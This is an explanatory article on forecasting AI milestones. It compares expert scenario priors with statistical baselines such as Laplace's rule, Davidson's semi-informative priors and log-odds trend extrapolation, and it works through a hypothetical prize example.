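# Expert scenarios as Bayesian priors for AI milestones, and how they score against base rates

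## What scenarios, priors and base rates are

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) draw mainly on expert accounts of how events might unfold and on the historical record. The expert accounts describe which technique might come next, who might build it and what it would make possible. The historical record covers how often researchers have reached similar goals and how long they took. A forecaster can turn either into a probability that AI will do a particular thing by a particular date. If the two probabilities differ, the forecaster has to decide how far to trust each.

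Suppose a foundation offers a prize every year to anyone whose AI system passes a hard, fixed test, and nobody wins for ten years. A researcher who knows the field well then predicts that a system will pass in two years. The researcher says that current systems fail because they cannot check their own intermediate steps, that two laboratories are close to fixing this, and that the fix will be ready next year. This account suggests a high probability that some system will pass within the next three years, while the ten years of failure suggest a low one. Which should set the starting probability, before any further news comes in?

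### The terms

A *milestone* is a dated, checkable AI achievement. "Some system passes the foundation's test within three years" qualifies, because anybody can look up the answer when the three years are over. "AI becomes as clever as people" does not. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, make much the same demand of forecasting targets, and the success they single out had a very clean one. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. (One hit, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence about how often such lines hold.)

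A *scenario* is a narrative of how events could unfold, including their causes and order. The researcher's account is one such scenario. In a rival scenario, the fix works on easy problems but fails on the foundation's test, and the prize goes unclaimed for another decade.

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and the *reference class* is the set of cases a forecaster counts. Suppose 40 earlier AI challenges had also stood unmet for ten years, and researchers met 10 of them in the next three years. Those 40 challenges are the reference class, and the base rate is 25%. Someone who looked only at this prize would find no successes in ten years. That gives a raw frequency of zero, which is surely too low for something people are working hard on. So even the "plain count" involves judgement, because the choice of reference class can change the answer a lot.

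A *prior* is the probability a forecaster gives an event before considering new evidence. If the forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance on Monday, and a laboratory publishes a relevant result on Tuesday, the prior is 25%. To form a *scenario prior*, the forecaster gives each of several scenarios a weight, estimates how probable the milestone is in each, and takes the weighted average.

Two more terms describe what happens on Tuesday. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence if a given scenario is true. The *posterior* is the probability that results from updating the prior on that evidence. Bayes' rule connects them. For scenarios $S_1, \dots, S_n$ that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and evidence $E$,

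$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)}{\sum_{j} P(E \mid S_j)\,P(S_j)}$$

Suppose the forecaster gives the researcher's account a prior of 40%, leaving 60% for everything else, and one of the two laboratories then shows a working demonstration. The forecaster thinks such a demonstration had a 60% chance of appearing if the account is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The posterior probability that the account is right is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 67%. Finding the probability of the prize takes a further step. If the forecaster had started from 5%, the same demonstration would have raised the probability of the account only to about 14%. The opening question matters because Bayes' rule shows how to update a prior but not how to choose one.

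*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen. A forecaster who answers every question with the correct base rate is well calibrated but never distinguishes a promising case from a hopeless one.

### Story first or count first

In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview with two forecasters, Joseph Matveyenko says he starts with historical data to establish a base rate before refining it with quantitative models. He had earned the top accuracy score over five months, but this is one person's habit, and the interview recommends it for defence and intelligence questions over short to medium horizons. AI milestones often have less historical data to draw on.

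One reason to be cautious about stories is that the probabilities of their steps multiply. The researcher's account has four steps: the diagnosis is right, the laboratories are close, the fix arrives next year, and a system passes the year after. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier steps have held, the whole account has a probability of 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. Each added detail makes the account more vivid but less probable. But a system might pass by some route the researcher never thought of, so the prize is at least as likely to be won as the account is to be true. The story therefore gives a probability of at least 41%, well above the 25% from the count.

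How far to rely on the count of past cases depends on whether they still resemble the present one. If the researcher has spotted a cause that was absent in all 40 earlier challenges, the count is out of date. If people said similar things about those challenges, the count already includes the effect of promising fixes, and raising the probability for this one counts that effect twice. An outsider can, in principle, check the second possibility by reading what experts wrote at the time.

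A single published story can also mislead about dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that *AI 2027* shows roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely, but the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Scenario planning and forecasting

Most professional scenario writers are not trying to produce a prior. Scenario planning came out of military studies at the RAND Corporation and spread to business through the oil company Shell, whose planners used it in the early 1970s to get managers to prepare for several possible futures instead of betting on the one they expected.

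The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the first edition, in 2023, the office listed five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13, and they picked the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition broadly keeps this approach but uses six uncertainties.

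The experts chose those five futures for variety, and the office places estimates of likelihood outside the project's scope, so the futures are not a prior with a fifth of the probability on each. They also overlap, since the office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, while Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive possibilities. The office also assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against the scenarios.

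*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, comes closer to a list that a forecaster could use. It sorts the possibilities into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These cover the full range of possible paces and hardly overlap. But Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign probabilities. The experts they consulted had low confidence in their ability to predict the pace, and the evidence up to October 2025 did not let the team dismiss any of the four classes. Declining may well have been honest, but it means that neither a plateau nor machines that broadly surpass people could count against the paper.

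Forecasters attach a probability to a question narrow enough for events to settle, so anyone can score them. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe the divide between scenarios and forecasts as one between plausibility and odds, and argue for combining the two. They had already made the case in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful" and forecasts "too narrow a glimpse" (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). In several of the six commentaries on their proposal, sceptics replied that people can quantify risk, but perhaps not deep uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science takes a similar view.

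The objection is strong for a question like what the economy of 2040 will look like, because nobody has a defensible list of the possibilities, and probabilities spread over a bad list mean little. It is weak for the foundation's prize, which has two possible outcomes and a closing date. Scenario planners also rely on something very like probability when they offer early warning signs, even if nobody writes down the numbers, because a sign can favour one future over another only if it is more probable in that future.

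*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) turns this link into a procedure developed between RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks them down into drivers and observable signals, and rewrites the signals as questions that events can settle. It picks the questions whose answers would be most informative and gives them to a crowd of forecasters. The team then feeds the crowd's probabilities back into the scenarios, and rethinks a scenario when a question resolves against one of its key assumptions. Agachi and colleagues call the approach exploratory. It is useful for setting a prior on a milestone because the team has to draw some checkable claims from each scenario early on.

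### Where surveys and scenarios stand among the methods

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) is the broadest recent survey of the field. It isn't a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed the drafting and checked the claims and citations. The report presents no new data and is best used as an overview of the methods. Its main chapters cover surveys, crowd forecasts, computing-power models and trends, and most of the material on scenarios and base rates is in an appendix.

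| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | A 2023 survey put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2047; the 2022 survey had 2060 | Wording shifts the answers; nobody has a track record on AGI |
| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 (in 2020) to about 2033 (early 2026) | Questions need narrow criteria, which probably makes the dates earlier |
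| Models based on computing power | Ajeya Cotra's median moved from about 2050 (in 2020) to about 2040 (in 2022) | Modest changes in assumptions move the date by decades |
| Trend extrapolation | From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time doubled about every seven months | Misses breakthroughs and plateaus |
| Scenario analysis | Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued for AGI by 2027 to 2030 | Plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole |
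| Base rates from past technologies | Tom Davidson's central estimates run from the 2030s to mid-century | Depends on what counts as one attempt |

The dates in the table do not all refer to the same achievement, so the gaps between rows overstate the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues trust the shift towards earlier dates across several methods more than any specific timeline prediction, which they rate as a signal of low robustness. However, the methods are less independent than they look. Survey respondents and people betting on markets both read the trend charts, so a shared mistake would move all the forecasts together. Base rates are useful here because they come from outside this group of methods. Sarma and colleagues make this point about Davidson's method, which they value more as a check on models that may have correlated errors than for its dates.

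The most serious limit they find is that AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a scored record of predicting it. Good calibration on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. There is also no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against the forecasting skill of good generalist forecasters. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled a small panel of experts on what the field should work on, and validating forecasts was already among the highest priorities.

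Sarma and colleagues mostly side with the planners on scenarios. They argue that AI policy should follow the example of defence ministries, which prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. This is sensible advice for deciding what to prepare for, but it is less helpful for dividing a fixed budget between preparations, which requires weighting the scenarios, at least implicitly. For that, the review recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who was accurate.

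### What a fair test needs

Suppose one forecaster trusts the researcher and gives the prize a 41% chance of being won within three years, while another trusts the record of 40 earlier challenges and gives it 25%. To learn whose method is better, somebody has to write down the scenario prior, including its weights, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, people may adjust the scenarios or weights afterward to fit what happened.

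The analyst has to write down the rule for the *statistical baseline*, the forecast made from past data alone, and its reference class just as early, though this is easier to overlook. An analyst who picks the class afterwards can make the expert look good or bad by choosing either the 40 challenges, which give 25%, or the prize's own ten years without a winner, which give a figure near zero. Both forecasts also have to be made for the same question, on the same date, and with the same information.

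The test also needs many outcomes. The 41% forecast looks better if a system wins the prize and the 25% forecast looks better if none does, but neither result would surprise either forecaster much. Across a hundred separate questions of this kind, the difference between 41 successes and 25 would be hard to mistake for luck, and a scoring rule can combine the results into a single comparison. But each question takes up to three years to settle, so the test requires either waiting or using old forecasts that were recorded at the time.

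## Building the statistical forecast that experts must beat

An analyst can build a statistical baseline without judging how close any laboratory is to a milestone. For most AI milestones, the analyst can assume that nothing changes, give every year some chance of success, or extend a trend. The choice usually depends on the available data. An analyst can extend a trend for a benchmark with years of scores, but not for the foundation's prize, where there are ten failures and no measure of how near anyone came.

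### No change

Under the no-change rule, the forecast for any later date is whatever is true today. If the best system scores 40% on a benchmark, the forecast is 40%, and if nobody has won a prize, the forecast is that nobody will have won it by then. The rule is crude but hard to beat over short periods, because most of the events people ask about don't happen in any given week.

Data from the research group Epoch AI show how quickly a forecast of no change becomes unreliable in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. After OpenAI's o1-mini set the record in September 2024, newer models broke it twelve times by June 2026, or about once every 53 days. Someone who forecast each week that the record would stand for another week would have been right about 87% of the time. No record stood for longer than 104 days, so a forecast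 that it would stand for another four months would have been wrong every time.

The no-change rule needs an adjustment for yes-or-no milestones. Taken literally, it gives a win a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a prior of zero. An analyst who wants to use this baseline for the prize should assign a small probability, say 2%, and state that it is a placeholder. The rule suits questions about the next few weeks, such as whether a record will fall this month, but it is a weak baseline for judging an expert's three-year AI forecast.

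### A chance every year

The *annual hazard* is the probability that somebody reaches a milestone in a given year if nobody has reached it before. If the hazard is a constant $h$, the chance of success within $t$ years is $1-(1-h)^t$. A constant hazard of 9.1% matches the 25% base rate from the 40 earlier challenges.

A constant hazard suits a process with a known and stable rate. Nobody knows the rate for a new research problem, and each year of failure is some evidence that it is low. The forecaster's hazard should therefore fall over time, even if the problem gets no harder. The average hazard in a batch of challenges also falls, because researchers solve the easy ones early and those still unsolved after ten years are mostly hard.

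Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how quickly such a probability should change, using the puzzle of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose every year has the same unknown probability $q$ of success, and that at the start all values of $q$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-q)^n$, so Bayes' rule gives each value of $q$ a weight proportional to that. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of $q$:

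$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(1-q)^n\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq}=\frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After the prize's ten failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance of a win next year. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/13, and after another failure it is 1/14. The chance that all three years fail is 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 11/14, so the chance of a win within three years is 1 − 11/14, or about 21%. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which avoids the useless raw frequency of zero.

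The 21% depends on counting in years. If the analyst counts the same decade as 120 failed months, the chance of success in the next 36 months is 1 − 121/157, or about 23%. The results differ because counting in years assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, while counting in months assumes 50% in the first month, which works out to 92% for the first year.

With less data the disagreement grows. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%, and a colleague who counts in years gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to let the slices of time shrink towards nothing. After $T$ years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is then

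$$1-\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

For the prize, with $T=10$ and $t=3$, this gives 23%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula, like Laplace's rule, is optimistic. It will overestimate the probability when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) begins by applying Laplace's rule to AGI. The field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But anyone who had used the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. The first-year figure was too high, because people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

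Davidson therefore imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only an annual note on how much work and computing power has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what this person should believe. The answer is "semi-informative" because it draws on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on how AI systems work or how good they are.

The forecaster first chooses a date to start counting from. Failures before that date should be only weak evidence about the chances afterwards, and 1956 is the natural choice. The forecaster then decides what counts as one trial, most simply a calendar year, and sets the *first-trial probability* $p$, the chance of success on the first trial as judged before anyone had tried. Laplace's rule fixes $p$ at 1/2, while Davidson's central choice is 1/300.

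Updating works as before, with a different imaginary record. In place of one success and one failure, the forecaster starts with one success and $1/p-1$ failures. After $n$ real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n+1/p}$$

With $p=1/2$ this is Laplace's $1/(n+2)$. With $p=1/300$ and 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. To get the chance over 16 years, the forecaster first multiplies each year's probability of failure, 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. The product is 363/379, so the chance of success is 16/379, or 4.2%, the same figure as in Davidson's report.

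The 64 years of failure barely changed the forecast. A forecaster who ignored them and kept the hazard at 1/300 would get 5.2%. If success was unlikely in any given year to begin with, 64 failures are about what one would expect, so they are little reason to lower the estimate. That people have been trying since the 1950s is therefore a weak argument for a very low probability of AGI. Someone who wants to go much below 4% has to argue that the annual chance of success looked lower than 1/300 at the outset.

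The first-trial probability matters far more. Setting it at 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9% and 1/50 gives 12%. The forecast for the prize is just as sensitive to it. If an analyst thinks such a contest has a 10% chance of producing a winner in its first year, ten years without one leave a 14% chance for the next three years, compared with 21% under Laplace's rule.

The starting date matters less, provided that $p$ is small. Davidson also tries the year 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. This raises the probability only from 4.2% to 4.8% with $p=1/300$, but from 8.9% to 12% with $p=1/100$. A sceptic might start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year since as a full trial would cut the probability to 0.2%, but far less research happened in a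 Bronze Age year than in 1990. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, the probability is about 3%.

### How 4% becomes 8%

A calendar year is also a poor measure of effort when a field is growing quickly. Davidson instead counts each 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial, and sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half years of typical growth. The 64 failed years become roughly 159, and the 16 years still to come become roughly 40. The same formula then gives 40/(159 + 300 + 39), or 8%. This is higher than the calendar-year forecast because the extra chances still to come outweigh the extra failures.

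The computing power behind the largest AI systems has grown faster still, and counting each 1% rise in it as a trial gives a probability of about 15%. This is the least reliable of the three figures because it depends on how much companies will spend on a single training run by 2036 and on when the count starts. Davidson tries spending of both $100 million and $100 billion, and gives half the weight to versions that start counting only once researchers had used about as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks.

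Davidson's overall estimate gives 30% of the weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. Applied to the three central figures, those weights give 8.1%. The full calculation also takes weight away from the versions that most expected AGI before 2020, and it comes to 7.5%, which the report rounds to 8%. Less and more optimistic inputs give anything from 1% to 18%. Extended to 2100, the central version reaches only about 20%, so its median date lies beyond this century. (The much earlier dates that Sarma and colleagues give for Davidson's method do not match the 2021 report.)

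Once the forecaster adds the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%, because fewer opportunities remain for it to arrive. Yet the record score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 in March 2023 to 155 in December 2025. The estimate misses this progress because it assumes a person in isolation who never hears about the systems. Davidson intends the 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted using evidence about what AI can do. Leaving out that evidence is a serious limitation when the estimate is used as a rival to expert forecasts today.

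### Does "the first trial" mean anything?

An obvious objection is that nobody can identify a first trial. No team could have built AGI in 1957, just as no number of ancient Greek inventors could have built an electric light bulb. For most inventions, the chance of success stays near zero until the prerequisites exist and then climbs, whereas in the calendar-year calculation the chance is highest in the first year and falls each year after that.

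Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic but replies that $p$ is shorthand for a belief about a much longer period and need not describe any actual year. A forecaster who thinks that a serious research field has a 25% chance of reaching a goal like this in its first hundred years should set $p$ to 1/300. The same value fits a forecaster who expects a 50% chance of success in the first 299 years. Dividing time into months instead of years doesn't change the forecast, as long as the forecaster keeps the belief about the century fixed and adjusts $p$ to match.

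Davidson also supports the reply with models in which researchers must solve several independent problems before they have AGI, which makes success in the 1950s almost impossible. If the chance of AGI over the first hundred years is held at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one problem, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimates stay close because the forecaster doesn't know how many of the problems researchers have already solved, and after six decades perhaps only one is left.

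This deals with the complaint about the name, but it fails if someone knows what is left to solve. If we know that three independent problems remain, each unsolved since 1956, the chance of success by 2036 falls from Laplace's 20% to 0.8%. A person who can list the missing pieces has the beginnings of a scenario, though, and the dispute is then no longer about the baseline.

### Which cases to count

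The first-trial probability has to come from somewhere, and Davidson takes it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
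| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson trusts the mathematical conjectures least, even though they have the best data, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class that Davidson finds most informative has weaker data. Its 11 examples had a median completion time of 75 years, and all were successes. Such lists leave out fields where people tried for a century without success, which is one reason for the cautious 1/300. Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the four classes, and calls all the arguments fairly weak.

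The prize involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose that only 8 of the 40 earlier challenges had a fixed test and a cash award, and that researchers met 4 of those 8 within three years. The narrow class gives 50% and the broad one 25%. The narrow class is more like the prize, but one different result would change its rate by 12.5 percentage points. An analyst can compromise by treating the broad class as, say, 12 imaginary cases with 3 successes, and adding the 8 real ones. That makes 7 successes in 20 cases, or 35%. The analyst has to guess the number 12, which reflects how relevant the other challenges are to the prize, because it can't be estimated from the data.

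An analyst can estimate the three-year chance by counting across challenges or by using only the prize's own ten years. The two estimates are close. The count of 10 in 40 gives 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so it is statistically indistinguishable from the 21% that Laplace's rule gives. But the prize's own record could not have produced 25%, because ten failures cap the three-year chance at 3/13, or 23%, even with $p$ close to 1. A higher estimate requires outside evidence, such as the fact that other old challenges were met at the 25% rate.

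For milestones that happen repeatedly, such as large jumps in a record, the starting date can bias the count. Analysts often start at the first known case. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving that case out of the count, because a window chosen to start there was certain to include it. The case therefore carries no information about how often such events occur.

### Extending a trend

When people can measure progress toward a milestone, counting only the past failures to reach it discards useful information. Davidson recommends extrapolation for quantities that have grown steadily, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Extrapolation also suits a milestone like "some system scores 90% on this benchmark by the end of next year", provided that the benchmark has a few years of comparable scores.

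The scores need a transformation before anyone draws a line through them. Suppose the best score on a test was 10% last year and is 20% now. A straight line gives 30% for next year, and it eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. The usual remedy is to work with the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 20% they are 1 to 4, so they have grown by a factor of 2.25. Another year of the same growth takes them to 9 to 16, which is a score of 36%. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor is the same as adding a constant to their logarithm, the *log-odds*:

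$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction. So the analyst fits a straight line to the log-odds and converts the result back.

| Years after the 10% score | Straight line through the scores | Straight line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 86% |
| 6 | 70% | 94% |

A system reaches 90% eight years after the first score on the straight line, and about five and a half years after it on the log-odds line.

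There is a better reason for the transformation than keeping scores below 100%. In the statistical model behind two of the indices in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the log-odds that a system answers a question correctly are $a(\theta-b)$. Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If ability grows by the same amount each year, so do the log-odds. (This is exact for a single question. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions climbs more gradually, so there the rule is an approximation.)

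Some tests also have a floor and a ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%, and errors in the answer key may make scores above 95% unattainable. For one of its indices, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the distance between floor and ceiling. With this correction, a rise from 32% to 39% on the four-option test becomes a rise from 10% to 20% of the available range. The forecast for the following year is then 50%, compared with 46% without the correction.

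The method works worst when scores are near zero. On a test with 100 questions, going from one right answer to two doubles the odds, so one lucky answer will make a line through those two results rise steeply. While scores remain near zero, a yearly chance of success may be the safer baseline.

### From a line to a probability

To turn the date a trend line gives into the probability a baseline needs, the analyst has to allow for uncertainty in the slope and for the scatter of results around the line. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adds the scatter, which produces a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The index has no maximum score, so Epoch AI can fit a straight line without converting the scores to log-odds.

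For the milestone "some model reaches 160 on the index", the top of the band crosses 160 in early January 2026, the line around 20 April, and the bottom of the band in July. So a record-setting model has about a 5% chance of scoring above 160 if it comes out in early January, 50% in late April and 95% in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 on 23 April, but this close match doesn't test the method, because Epoch AI included that model when fitting the line.

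The band is also reliable only if the trend continues. In December 2024, the band around the trend line for the older type of model ran from about 129 to 139. That month OpenAI released o1, which scored 143.

### Which years to fit

The o1 model was one of the first *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecast for the index therefore depends heavily on which years of data the analyst fits.

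In late December 2024, o1 held the record at 143, and a forecaster might have wanted to predict when a system would reach 160. The older models' rate of 6 points a year gives November 2027. A forecaster who thought reasoning models had changed the trend might have fitted only those, but just two, o1-mini and o1, had set records. They imply 23 points a year and a date of September 2025. The older models' rate was stable but out of date, while the more current rate, based on only two records, was mostly noise. The later rate of 14 points a year gives March 2026, within six weeks of the actual date, but nobody could have known that rate in December 2024.

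Even with hindsight, estimates of when the break happened differ. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis reached back to December 2021, and the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and on that measure Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations might be more continuous than a model with one breakpoint allows, so there may have been no single break.

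The most careful attempt to choose between curves is Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which compares how well they forecast. Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each to the early data, measured the error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This imitates real forecasting and penalises curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of the four measures, with the reasoning-model line two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI does not commit to a precise growth rate. A six-month test also provides little evidence about which curve to trust over five years.

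On the fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems from a benchmark called WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Systems get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in slope. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did accelerate lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them. An analyst forecasting a milestone in another field, such as legal work, should hesitate to use the steeper slope, and so has to choose a reference class for the trend as well as a time window.

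An analyst who builds a baseline therefore also uses judgement, mainly in choosing the reference class and the trend window, and these choices can decide whether an expert beats the baseline. Suppose an expert had said in December 2024 that some system would reach 160 in July 2027. That date would have been about 15 months too late, so the expert would have beaten a baseline from the older models, which was 18 months late, but lost to one from the two newest, which was seven months early. An analyst who cannot defend one window over the other should register both forecasts in advance and report how the expert did against each.

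## Turning expert scenarios into a probability distribution

Based on the count of 40 earlier challenges, the prize has a 25% chance of being won within three years. Laplace's rule gives 21%. The researcher who expects a winner in two years hasn't given a probability. To compare that prediction with the baselines, a forecaster has to convert the researcher's scenario and the competing ones into a probability that the prize is won by each date.

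### The procedure

The scenarios must be mutually exclusive, so the forecaster defines them by what happens to the researcher's fix. In the fast scenario, the diagnosis is right, the laboratories really are close, and a fix that works on hard problems arrives next year. In the slow scenario, the fix works only on easy problems, and the laboratories accept that and lose interest in the test.

Neither scenario's description includes a winner. If the fast scenario included a system passing the test, the probability of a winner in that scenario would be 100% by definition, and the scenario's weight would have to reflect all the uncertainty.

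The forecaster then adds a "none of these" option to cover the possibility that no fix arrives, or that somebody passes in a way neither story mentions. Without this option, two stories about a single fix would have to share all the probability.

The weights must sum to one. The forecaster gives each of the three steps in the fast scenario about a 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps have held. The chance of all three is therefore about 22%, which the forecaster rounds down to 20%. The forecaster gives the slow scenario 30% and "none of these" 50%.

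Each scenario then needs its own probability distribution for the milestone date. This comes from *elicitation*, the procedure that turns a person's beliefs into stated probabilities. An interviewer might ask an expert to suppose that the fix works on hard problems, and then to name the dates by which the chance of a winner reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. It is simpler to use a constant annual hazard, here 40% in the fast scenario, 2% in the slow one and 10% for "none of these". The 10% is a reasonable default for a scenario that describes no particular course of events, because it is close to the 9.1% that matches the 40 earlier challenges.

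Let $T$ be the time until somebody wins, $w_i$ the weight of scenario $i$, and $F_i(t)$ the chance of a winner by time $t$ if that scenario holds. The scenario prior is then

$$P(T\le t)=\sum_i w_i F_i(t)$$

Statisticians call such a weighted average of distributions a *mixture*.

| Scenario | Weight | Annual hazard | Winner within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
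| Fast | 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| None of these | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Slow | 0.3 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Mixture | 1.0 | | 14% | 31% | 58% |

For three years, the sum is 0.2 × 78% + 0.5 × 27% + 0.3 × 6%, or 31%. The fast scenario has a fifth of the weight but contributes half the total. If the forecaster had left out "none of these" and scaled the other two weights up to 0.4 and 0.6, the answer would have been 35%.

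Averaging the scenarios' three-year probabilities gives 31%. Averaging their first-year hazards gives 13.6%, and holding that rate constant for three years gives 35.5%, which is too high. The average hazard should fall over time, because each year without a winner is evidence against the fast scenario.

Moving 10 points of weight to the fast scenario raises the result to 36% if the points come from "none of these" and to 38% if they come from the slow scenario. The change equals the weight shifted times the gap between the two scenarios' chances. Either change is larger than the gap between the two statistical baselines, 21% and 25%, so the weights deserve at least as much justification as the choice of formula.

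Cutting the fast scenario's weight from 20% to about 8%, and giving the difference to "none of these", lowers the mixture's probability to the 25% base rate. This forecaster and someone who trusts the base rate therefore disagree about how much weight the researcher's account deserves, and they can look for evidence on that.

### Why one story is not a prior

Using the researcher's date directly has two problems. A detailed story is improbable as a whole because the chances of its steps multiply, though in experiments vivid detail has made stories seem more likely. The story also gives no range around its date. A researcher who writes "in two years" might be astonished if it took three, or unsurprised if it took ten.

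The date can also mislead, because a story usually follows the events its author finds most likely. Its date is therefore closer to a *mode* (the single most probable year) than to a *median* (the year by which the chance reaches 50%). These two years are far apart for the prize.

For example, suppose the hazard in the fast scenario follows the researcher's schedule instead of staying at 40%, so that it is 10% in the first year, while the fix is unfinished, and 50% in each year after that. The chance of a win within three years in that scenario is still about 78%. In the mixture, the most probable year for a win is now the second, as the researcher said, but the probability of a win that year is only 14%. The median is the eighth year.

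A researcher who held exactly this distribution could honestly write a story in which somebody wins in two years, but a reader who took that date as the median would be six years too early. The median is later because a win can't come before today but could be decades away. *AI 2027* has the same gap, since most of its authors' median dates were later than its title suggests.

### LEAP and its three scenarios

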